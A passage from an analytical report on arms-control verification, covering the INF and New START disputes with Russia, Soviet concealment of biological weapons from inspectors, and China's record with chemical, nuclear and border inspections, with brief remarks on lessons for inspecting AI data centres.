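American intelligence agencies found the 9M729 missile without inspectors, since INF inspections had already ended. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account in November 2018. He said that Russia had begun testing in the late 2000s and had used a loophole. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a truck to less than 500. Russia was able to develop a banned missile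 by combining tests that might each look legal.

American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. They did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and in the meantime Russian officials said they did not know what the Americans were talking about. After the Americans named it, the Russian government acknowledged the missile but said it was legal.

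On 23 January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés a missile's launcher and canister at a park near Moscow, and said that the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend. An inspection of that kind could not have established the range, which depends on fuel, engine and weight, and the officers displayed only the canister, not the missile inside it. The 1987 visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar had the same weakness.

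Russian officials also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by building a missile defence site in Romania, because its launchers were similar to those that fire cruise missiles from American ships. American officials replied that the site could launch only defensive interceptors. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later it fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same family. The test made the Russian complaint look more reasonable, but it did not prove that the launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

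The case against the 9M729 has since become stronger. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and wants Western help, but its officials were describing wreckage and flight paths, and NATO governments had backed the American finding in 2018.

Inspections may not explain why Russia broke the INF Treaty and complied with New START. New START inspections ran throughout the dispute, after INF inspections had ended, but longer INF inspections might not have caught the missile. They covered listed sites, and the permanent monitors were stationed outside a ballistic missile factory, whereas a different company designed the disputed missile. Russia also had a stronger motive to break the INF Treaty. Putin had complained since 2007 that it barred Russia and the United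 States from having missiles that Russia's neighbours were building.

### From a pause to a suspension

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic, but they continued to exchange data. They were still discussing how to restart inspections when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the podcast *New New START or New Finish?*, the American arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2022) asked how anyone could carry out inspections during a conventional war.

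In August 2022 the United States tried to resume inspections by announcing a visit. On 8 August Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, and argued that Western sanctions and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. American officials said nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. In November Russia called off a meeting in Cairo where the two sides were to discuss the matter.

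On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He cited Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, which he said NATO had helped to carry out, and called it absurd for NATO countries to ask to inspect those bases. The treaty covered the bombers at Engels, which Ukraine had struck in December 2022. Putin's argument resembles the Soviet objection to Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for aerial photography, except that in 2023 the bases were actually under attack. It also does not explain why Russia stopped sending data about missiles beyond the reach of Ukrainian drones.

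Russia promised to stay within New START's limits and to keep announcing missile launches. The United States called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in return. Satellites still showed the silos and submarines, but American officials could no longer be sure how many warheads they carried. The State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during parts of 2024, but could not confirm it.

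The war in Ukraine and the hostility around it were therefore the immediate cause of the breakdown. The COVID-19 pandemic had already interrupted inspections, and refusing to resume them was easier than expelling inspectors from a working programme would have been. Domestic repression on its own had not ended inspections in the preceding decade, but it probably contributed indirectly. By 2022 Russia had no parliament, court or national broadcaster able to resist a decision to invade, and nobody inside the country could punish Putin for leaving the treaty.

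### After February 2026

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year after it expired, if the United States did the same. He did not offer to readmit inspectors. Donald Trump at first called the offer a good idea but later turned it down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

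Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Any such deal produced little. That August, after six months without limits, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not holding any dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

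Each side blames the other for the end of New START. In Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), published by a Russian state outlet, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva blamed Washington for the failure to extend the treaty. He said that Washington had declared it was ready to use its spare nuclear capacity, presumably by putting stored warheads back on its missiles. His account leaves out Russia's refusal to allow inspections for more than three years. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) also criticizes Trump for letting the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate another. That criticism is fair with regard to the treaty's limits, although the deal Trump declined would have kept them without the means to verify them.

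US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The leaders also set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. In early December, the United States was still not negotiating nuclear limits with Russia or China, and no American inspector had visited a Russian missile base for more than six and a half years.

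## The Soviet biological weapons programme: what stayed hidden

While American officers were measuring SS-20s at Soviet missile bases, Soviet scientists were developing biological weapons, which an international treaty had banned since 1975. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze denied the programme existed even after a defector had given the details to Britain and the United States. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted to it in 1992, but foreign inspectors never gained access to the military laboratories. The case shows that a state can allow inspections of one part of its arsenal while hiding another.

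### A ban without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and that November President Richard Nixon ended the American programme. The British draft covered research and provided for on-site verification. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions from the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, therefore bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but gives nobody the right to check compliance. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

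At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Soviet biology lagged behind the West's, and Zilinskas explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that biologists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering to get the field established.

American deception may have helped them. The FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that this did not affect the decision, and notes that the Central Committee papers he has seen never mention the deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what persuaded the leadership in 1971.

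### The civilian cover

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that ran pharmaceutical and research institutes. About 15 percent of the institutes' work was civilian, according to Leitenberg's slides for the University of Maryland (2013). Local people heard that an institute did civilian research, and behind that was a second cover story, that it worked on defence against biological weapons. Few employees were cleared to know that the work was offensive, though one of the programme's senior scientists thought that only a child could have failed to guess. At the institute in Koltsovo, in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance.

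Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Staff estimates vary much more. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, writes of several thousand scientists and technicians in Biopreparat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons for AI agreements, gives a figure of more than 50,000 people, which presumably includes factory workers and support staff.

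At least seven of the programme's factories were meant to start production on orders from Moscow if a major war seemed near, so an inspector could have walked through one in peacetime without finding a weapon.

Western governments had suspected the programme for years. In 1979 anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. From 1984 the US government told Congress every year that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. Wasil and colleagues write that the programme came to light only through defectors, but that is true only of its scale.

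### Preparing for inspectors who might come

The Politburo was discussing the programme by November 1986, two months after the Stockholm agreement. Negotiators in Geneva were working on a chemical weapons ban, and Soviet leaders expected the ban to bring foreign visitors. They planned to destroy the biological stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons within about 18 months, but keep the research. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat then won repeated extensions, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989.

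The prospect of inspection therefore persuaded the leadership to give up the stocks, which an inspector would recognise, but keep the laboratories, which could pass as civilian. The Soviet Union's voluntary declarations under the convention during Gorbachev's years described a purely defensive programme.

At a meeting in London in April 1989, American and Soviet scientists also discussed what an inspection visit could reveal and what rules it might need, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1989). In October the Americans went to Moscow and then toured a military medical institute in Leningrad. Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in the same city, defected to Britain.

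### The protests of 1990

Pasechnik defected in the same month that Shevardnadze told parliament about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Soviet officials realised that he could expose the programme, and they disagreed about how much to say. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Katayev's papers to trace this disagreement.

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft proposal to tell the West that an investigation into the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under way and to exchange some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, who had offered to dismantle the radar in 1988, withdrew the wording the next day. Katayev, who had privately conceded in 1986 that the radar broke the ABM Treaty, and another Central Committee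 official complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information.

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, and their governments said they wanted to settle the matter quietly. Three days later James Baker handed Shevardnadze a paper about the programme on the drive to Zagorsk, a monastery town that also had one of the Defence Ministry's biological weapons institutes. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true, but would check.

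Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw military industry wrote the official reply. When Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought it to Karpov, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to the University of Maryland slides.

Officials met twice in July to draft what Shevardnadze would tell Baker on 1 August. He was to say "We have no biological weapons", according to the resulting talking points, *Biological weapons* (1990). They also offered visits to any site the Americans had named and invited American scientists to work there. Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs and added that "lying is always unproductive".

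### How much Gorbachev knew

Leitenberg says that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while denying it to Bush, Baker and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. His slides list only four people who knew everything: Gorbachev, Yazov, Lev Zaikov (the Politburo member responsible for military industry) and the head of the KGB. The 1986 discussions support Leitenberg, because Gorbachev led the Politburo.

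Hoffman is more cautious and finds Gorbachev's role unclear before 15 May 1990. On that day, the day after the joint protest, Zaikov sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme, which Gorbachev had requested. Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had developed 12 biological agents and the means to use them. Gorbachev therefore knew by May 1990 at the latest that his country had broken the convention.

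But Zaikov omitted some facts and slanted others, and he claimed that the United States had a programme too. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, which fits poorly with his claim that Gorbachev knew everything. Gorbachev first told Western leaders that he would find out, and later that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. He may have believed that officials had carried out the plan to destroy the stocks. The evidence that he knew about past violations is strong, but it does not show how much he knew about the work still going on.

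Either answer shows the risk of relying on a leader's word. If Gorbachev knew, he chose to lie about biological weapons while he was opening missile bases. If he did not know, officials in a closed state were able to hide a programme of this size from its leader. He was also politically weak. By late 1990 the Baltic republics were trying to leave the Soviet Union, food was short, and he was turning for support to the KGB and the military, the institutions he would have had to confront over the programme.

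### The visits of January 1991

The terms of the first visits took months to negotiate, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 an American and British team went to four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

- At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of test chambers and some of the laboratories.
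- At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were doing research on smallpox, and senior officials contradicted them.
- At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers were for agricultural projects and that milling machines were for grinding salt.

The team could not work through documents, and the two sides argued about taking samples. Its members left more suspicious than they had arrived, but Kelly concedes that neither these visits nor the later ones produced conclusive evidence of a violation. Inspectors at a missile base compared what they saw with a Soviet declaration, whereas this team had only intelligence reports and Pasechnik's account.

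Gorbachev had issued the invitation without conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites and saw derelict equipment from before 1969. The team claimed that the United States had kept a biological weapons capability in reserve. Alibek, who had taken part in the exchanges on the Soviet side, defected the next year and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived their visitors.

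### Yeltsin's admission and the three-power agreement

In 1992 Yeltsin privately told the American and British governments that the Soviet Union had lied about the programme. Under American pressure he also admitted the programme publicly, and on 11 April he issued a decree banning any work that breached the convention. But according to Leitenberg, the officers who had advised him in January to continue the programme kept their posts.

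Another defector from the Leningrad institute then reported that illegal work was continuing. Russian, British and American officials met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992 and agreed on a joint statement, reproduced in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site "at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and video recording. On paper, these rights went well beyond those in the INF Treaty, which confined inspectors to listed sites. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up a working group.

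*Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reported that a senior American official believed the Russian military was responsive to civilian direction, but doubted that the Russians in the room knew everything that had happened over the previous 20 years. The official's doubt about what they knew has held up better than the belief that the military was responsive to civilians.

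In November 1992 a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute, but the American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. Western experts then visited four more facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard (1999), the British parliamentary record. Two were factories that shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. The hosts used legal boundaries to define each site, so the visitors could enter the buildings next door only by giving up a visit somewhere else. Even so, at three of the four facilities they found signs of a weapons programme, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons.

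Russian teams made return visits in early 1994, including two to sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection protocol for the convention. American officials also argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat.

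Russian negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules before anyone visited a military site, and asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Leitenberg blames the Russian Defence Ministry and its industrial allies for the collapse of the talks. Kelly also sees a lack of collective resolve, and notes that the talks ended with an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister that the United States never answered. Russia bears most of the blame because it withheld access to the sites that mattered most, but the United States had stopped pushing.

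The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014, though this does not prove that they make weapons. As Zilinskas notes, Russian officials under Putin have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and Dando and Whitby (2025) thought it unlikely to get them soon.

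### Why the missile bases opened and the laboratories did not

| | Intermediate-range missiles | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Legal until the treaty took effect, with three years to destroy them | Illegal from 1975 |
| Soviet declaration | Listed missiles and their locations | Claimed a purely defensive programme |
| What inspectors looked for | Objects of known length and diameter | Equipment that a vaccine plant might also use |
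| Right of entry | Short-notice inspections of listed sites | None until 1992, then non-military sites only |
| Cost of telling the truth | Low | A confession of years of cheating |
| What Moscow got in return | The removal of American missiles from Europe | No matching cut, since the United States had already given up its weapons |

Military secrecy does not explain the difference. Hoffman recounts that in July 1989 Velikhov took American visitors to Chelyabinsk-40, a top-secret complex that had made plutonium for Soviet bombs. A tour of Biopreparat might have exposed a crime, but this visit did not, because making plutonium was legal.

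The legal ban does not fully explain the secrecy either, because the Krasnoyarsk radar was also illegal and Shevardnadze admitted it. But satellites had photographed the radar, and the United States refused to conclude a strategic arms treaty while it stood. A biological weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory from above, and often from inside. Inspectors of AI data centres would face the same difficulty. American and British leaders also kept their protests private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. They raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Bush signed START at the end of that month with the dispute unresolved.

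The lack of a treaty right mattered most once the visitors had arrived. In the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk, the American commander could declare a breach of the treaty. But the team at Obolensk had come by invitation, so the hosts could close a laboratory without breaking any inspection agreement.

Political change led Russia to admit the programme, but it did not give outsiders access to the military laboratories. Kelly thinks the investigation would have been impossible earlier, and within months of taking over, Yeltsin acknowledged what Gorbachev had denied for nearly two years. Yet in 1992, when Russia had an elected president and a much freer press, the officers who had run the programme still decided who could enter those laboratories.

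## China's record with foreign inspectors

China has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country, even though it has had no political opening comparable to Russia's. It has also opened some civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors and let officers from Russia and Central Asia inspect its troops near their shared borders. But foreign inspectors have not yet visited a Chinese nuclear missile base or warhead store under any arms treaty.

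### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. China ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025).

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare the plants that handle chemicals with possible military uses, and inspectors check whether the plants match their declarations. In March 2015 China declared 1,425 industrial facilities, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, its official report on carrying out the convention. Of these, 38 handled chemicals that are closely related to chemical weapons and have few large commercial uses. Another 176 handled chemicals that industry uses in bulk but an army could misuse. The other 1,211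 made ordinary organic compounds, with equipment that someone might convert to make weapons.

The OPCW had carried out 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The total had reached 710 by March 2025. These are Chinese figures, but Chinese diplomats cite similar ones to the OPCW, which would notice an exaggeration.

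Inspectors have made many visits to China, but its chemical industry is so large that at the 2016 rate of 28 visits a year, they would need about 50 years to see every declared facility once. They concentrated on the riskier plants that year, making visits equal to about a fifth of the most sensitive group and about one in 90 of the ordinary plants. They took and analysed samples on only one visit. Inspections like these are a reasonable check on whether declared plants are doing what their owners reported, but they provide little information about undeclared plants.

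China also gains from the convention. Another 11 inspections in 2016 concerned chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. According to the white paper, these weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since then. The convention requires Japan to pay for destroying them. Japan has missed four deadlines, and international inspectors help China hold it to its obligations. Membership also spares China's chemical industry, the world's largest, from the convention's restrictions on trade in some chemicals with non-members.

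China has built a bureaucracy to receive the inspectors. A committee of ministries coordinates the visits, an office in the industry ministry handles daily work, and provinces have their own agencies, as do some cities and counties with many chemical plants. China said in a statement published by the OPCW (2025) that it paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget.

The pandemic interrupted this routine. China acknowledged in another statement, published by the OPCW (2022), that its travel restrictions would prevent the organisation from completing that year's industrial inspections. The pandemic had also halted the New START inspections, which never resumed. OPCW inspectors did return to China, and the total rose by nine in the first three months of 2025.

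### American limits on chemical inspections

Washington ratified the convention on the same day as China, and the following year Congress limited what inspectors could do in the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security. It also forbids sending samples from an American inspection to a laboratory abroad, so foreign laboratories cannot check the results.

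The convention does not give its members this right of refusal. Its strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which one member can demand at any site, declared or not, in another member country. The host may cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go, but it has to let them in. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how either China or the United States would respond. If China wanted to keep inspectors out on security grounds, it could cite the American law as a precedent.

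### Civilian nuclear plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires most of its members to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt, but all five have volunteered some civilian plants, mainly to reassure other countries that safeguards would not put those countries at a commercial disadvantage.

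China was the last of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to offer some of its nuclear facilities for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It made the offer at the IAEA's annual conference in 1985, soon after the first inspection of civilian nuclear facilities in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. A formal agreement followed in 1988. China has now offered 30 facilities, including power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

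The IAEA inspects few of the nuclear facilities China has offered for inspection. It chooses partly based on what it can learn about new methods or equipment. For example, it selected a reactor with an unusual gas-cooled design and worked out with China how to safeguard it. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear arms control (2026) lists only two Chinese facilities under safeguards in 2024. One was an enrichment plant, a type of facility that can make bomb material as well as reactor fuel. The IAEA does not publish the number of visits.

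Safeguards at such a plant can show that the material China placed under them stayed in peaceful use, but not whether China is making bomb material somewhere else, which the NPT allows it to do. The agreements also let the nuclear powers withdraw material from safeguards under agreed procedures.

In 1997 the IAEA drafted a model "additional protocol" to help its inspectors look for activities that a country had not declared. The model gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the usual safeguarded plants. China signed a protocol in December 1998 and, by its own account, was the first of the five nuclear powers to bring one into force, in March 2002. But each nuclear power wrote its own version. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) found that China had removed every article on complementary access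 and on wide-area environmental sampling, which looks for traces of nuclear work in air, water and soil.

The remaining articles mainly require China to report nuclear work it does for or with countries that have no nuclear weapons. These reports may help the IAEA notice if one of those countries hides something it obtained from China, but they give inspectors no new access to China itself.

| | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access in its protocol |
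|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | None |
| Russia | One store | None |
| France | One fuel plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Limited |
| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two stores | Limited |
| United States | One store | Full, except where national security is involved |

The United States adopted the whole model text but added an exception for national security. Uribe and her colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, explain that Washington can invoke the exception without giving a reason, and that it protects everything under the Defense Department. The American protocol is therefore much broader than the Chinese one, though it too excludes the weapons programme.

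The United States has not always insisted on IAEA inspections in China either. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with China did not require safeguards on American nuclear exports, according to a U.S. government assessment. The assessment argued that China's own interests would discourage it from diverting the exports to weapons, because doing so would end the cooperation and badly damage relations with the United States. It found no evidence that China had used its first nuclear power stations to support its weapons programme.

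### Troops on the northern border

China's border agreements brought foreign officers to working military units. On 24 April 1990, less than a year after the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, China and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for reducing their forces along the border. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan continued the talks as one side.

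The five countries signed a first agreement in Shanghai in April 1996. It required them to disclose military exercises near the border and let them observe and inspect each other's troop movements by invitation, according to UN Peacemaker's *Agreement between Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and China on Confidence Building*. A year later, in Moscow, they signed a treaty that limited their forces near the border and gave each side a right to inspect.

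The treaty covers a zone 100 kilometres deep on each side of the border. Its text, in zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement*, sets the same ceilings for China as for the other four countries together:

| | Eastern sector | Western sector | Total for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, air force and air defence personnel | 119,400 | 11,000 | 130,400 |
| Tanks | 3,810 | 90 | 3,900 |
| Armoured vehicles | 5,670 | 220 | 5,890 |
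| Artillery pieces | 4,510 | 30 | 4,540 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 0 | 290 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 0 | 434 |

Each side could also keep 55,000 border guards in the zone. The two sides had 24 months to make the reductions. They exchange data on their units, personnel and main equipment, which inspectors can check on the ground. Neither side may publish the data or pass them to another country without the other's consent.

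By 2017 the two sides had carried out more than 140 inspections along some 7,600 kilometres of border, or about seven a year, according to *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua was citing the army's newspaper, which also reported that forces in the zone were below the limits. Outsiders cannot check that claim against the declarations, because they are confidential. But the other governments had their own inspectors and a strong interest in knowing how many Chinese troops were nearby. They were still taking part after twenty years, which suggests that they found the system useful. The treaty originally ran to the end of 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

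The negotiators left out the most sensitive forces. Russian government experts said the treaty would not affect strategic missiles, long-range aircraft or naval forces, even inside the zone (Business Standard, 1997). The agreement was also easier for Beijing to accept because the Soviet collapse had weakened the armies across the border, and China's main military concern in the mid-1990s was Taiwan, thousands of kilometres from most of the zone.

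### The test-ban talks

China was much warier of inspection in the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, held in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. Inspectors looking for signs of a secret test might need to search the area around a nuclear test site. The negotiators had to decide who could send them and on what evidence.

In the negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless a majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council voted to stop it. China wanted to require approval from two-thirds of the council. They settled on requiring 30 votes, which was closer to China's position, so a government that suspects a test must persuade most of the council before inspectors can travel.

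China also objected to letting governments justify an inspection request with evidence from their own satellites and other intelligence systems. It preferred to rely on the treaty's international network of monitoring stations, whose data all members can see. Chinese diplomats argued that only a few rich countries had advanced systems of their own, so those countries could accuse others but would be hard to accuse themselves. The point was fair, but excluding national intelligence would have discarded some of the best evidence of a small or muffled test. The final text allows such evidence if a country gathered it in line with international law.

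China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty cannot enter into force until both China and the United States ratify it, and neither has, so China has never had to admit a test-ban inspection. It has still helped draft the inspectors' manual and agreed to host a laboratory and 11 monitoring stations, ten of which are complete. Chinese staff help run a system that monitors for nuclear tests worldwide, including in China, but the stations do not give foreigners access to China's test site.

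### Nuclear talks and the Wuhan investigation

China has also refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons with the United States and Russia. In its April 2026 report to the NPT's members, the Foreign Ministry called three-way talks "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" at this stage because China's forces were far smaller than theirs. It wants the United States and Russia to make large, verifiable cuts first. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* quotes the Pentagon's assessment that China shows "no appetite" for arms control talks.

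China's nuclear arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but it is growing, and the world has learnt about this mostly from sources outside China. For example, Arms Control Today describes how independent analysts used satellite images to show that China had enlarged a site in Sichuan that makes warhead cores and assembles warheads. Inspectors could establish what the site produces, but China is not party to any agreement that would let them in for that purpose.

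Outside arms control, the search for the origin of COVID-19 tested how China treats foreign investigators when their findings might embarrass it. An international team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) went to Wuhan in January and February 2021. Some members later said that Chinese officials had given them summaries of the earliest known cases but withheld the raw data. The officials cited patient privacy. That July the WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan and said it showed arrogance towards science. In June 2025 the WHO's advisers on the virus's origin reported that China had still not provided important data, including many genetic sequences from early patients.

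The white paper cites China's release of the virus's complete genome as evidence of openness. The release was valuable, but it left open questions about the first patients and the laboratories. The WHO had no treaty right to enter a laboratory, so its team, like the visitors to Biopreparat in 1991, depended on an invitation. China's refusal is not evidence that the virus came from a laboratory, since a government worried about blame might have refused whatever the origin.

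### Why Beijing objects to transparency

The Foreign Ministry's 2026 report says each country should decide for itself how much to disclose, according to its own security and circumstances. Nuclear powers differ in the size of their forces and the threats they face, so the ministry thinks they should not all have to be equally open. It warns that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability".

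The argument in Beijing's official documents assumes that transparency favours the stronger side, though they do not say so outright. Soviet officials objected to Eisenhower's 1955 plan for aerial photography for much the same reason, fearing that it would show a stronger enemy where to aim.

This is a good reason to hide the locations of mobile missiles. It is a weaker reason to withhold the total number of warheads, because an enemy could not use that number to find targets, although a low total might encourage an attack. The argument also weakens as China's arsenal grows.

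China offers statements of policy instead. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise the ministry calls "the most practical measure of transparency". No inspector could check it, because it concerns what a future leader would decide. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) thought detailed disclosure about the arsenal had never been likely.

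Beijing reveals some things when it chooses. It displayed new nuclear missiles at a parade in September 2025. In March 2026 it took ambassadors and other officials from nearly 20 countries to an abandoned, unfinished nuclear plant in Chongqing. It also gives some countries advance notice of certain missile launches. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes this as accepting transparency selectively and "on its own terms". Neither the parade nor the tour gave visitors a way to check what else China had.

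The ministry accepts that inspections can make disarmament treaties more credible, but wants each treaty to have its own rules. China also supports a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention and a verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear bombs. Neither position has yet required much of China. The United States rejected the draft biological inspection protocol in 2001, and the conference where China insists on negotiating the bomb-material ban has been deadlocked for decades. These positions may be sincere, but they are weaker evidence than the chemical inspections, for which China has had to admit inspectors to its factories hundreds of times.

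### How close inspectors have come to vital programmes

Reciprocity helps explain the border treaty, which gave each side the same limits and inspection rights, and the chemical inspections, since the convention binds China's rivals too. It does not explain the nuclear safeguards, which China accepted voluntarily without receiving any right to inspect American or Russian plants.

All three arrangements involved several countries or an international agency, and none gave the United States the right to send its own inspectors to China. This probably made them easier to accept, because Beijing could present inspection as a shared obligation rather than a concession to its main rival. However, the test-ban treaty and the Wuhan investigation were also international, and China resisted intrusive access in both.

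The record fits better with the view that China accepted inspections when little was at stake. Visits to chemical plants may expose trade secrets, but they pose little security risk if China has no weapons programme to hide. China chose which nuclear facilities to offer for inspection. The border treaty carried the greatest military risk, since Russian officers could inspect Chinese units and equipment they might one day have to fight. Yet Russia was weak when it signed, and the treaty did not cover the missiles, bombers and ships that mattered most to China's defence against the United States.

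China's record therefore shows that a closed state can accept regular foreign inspections for decades without liberalising, but not that China would accept them at a programme it considered vital, as the Soviet Union did when it opened its SS-20 bases. The enrichment plant is technically closer to China's nuclear weapons programme than any other site China has opened, and inspectors go there because Beijing listed it as a civilian facility.

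## What made closed states accept inspection

Scholars offer four explanations for the Soviet decision to open missile bases to inspectors: new leaders and ideas, economic decline and Western pressure, a favorable bargain, and a lower estimate of what inspectors could learn. A good explanation should also account for what stayed closed to inspectors, so the other cases help test these four.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uppsala University, rated the verification terms of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of different checks and the depth of access. The table includes these scores where they exist. They are based on a treaty's written terms, so New START rates highly even though its inspections stopped in 2020.

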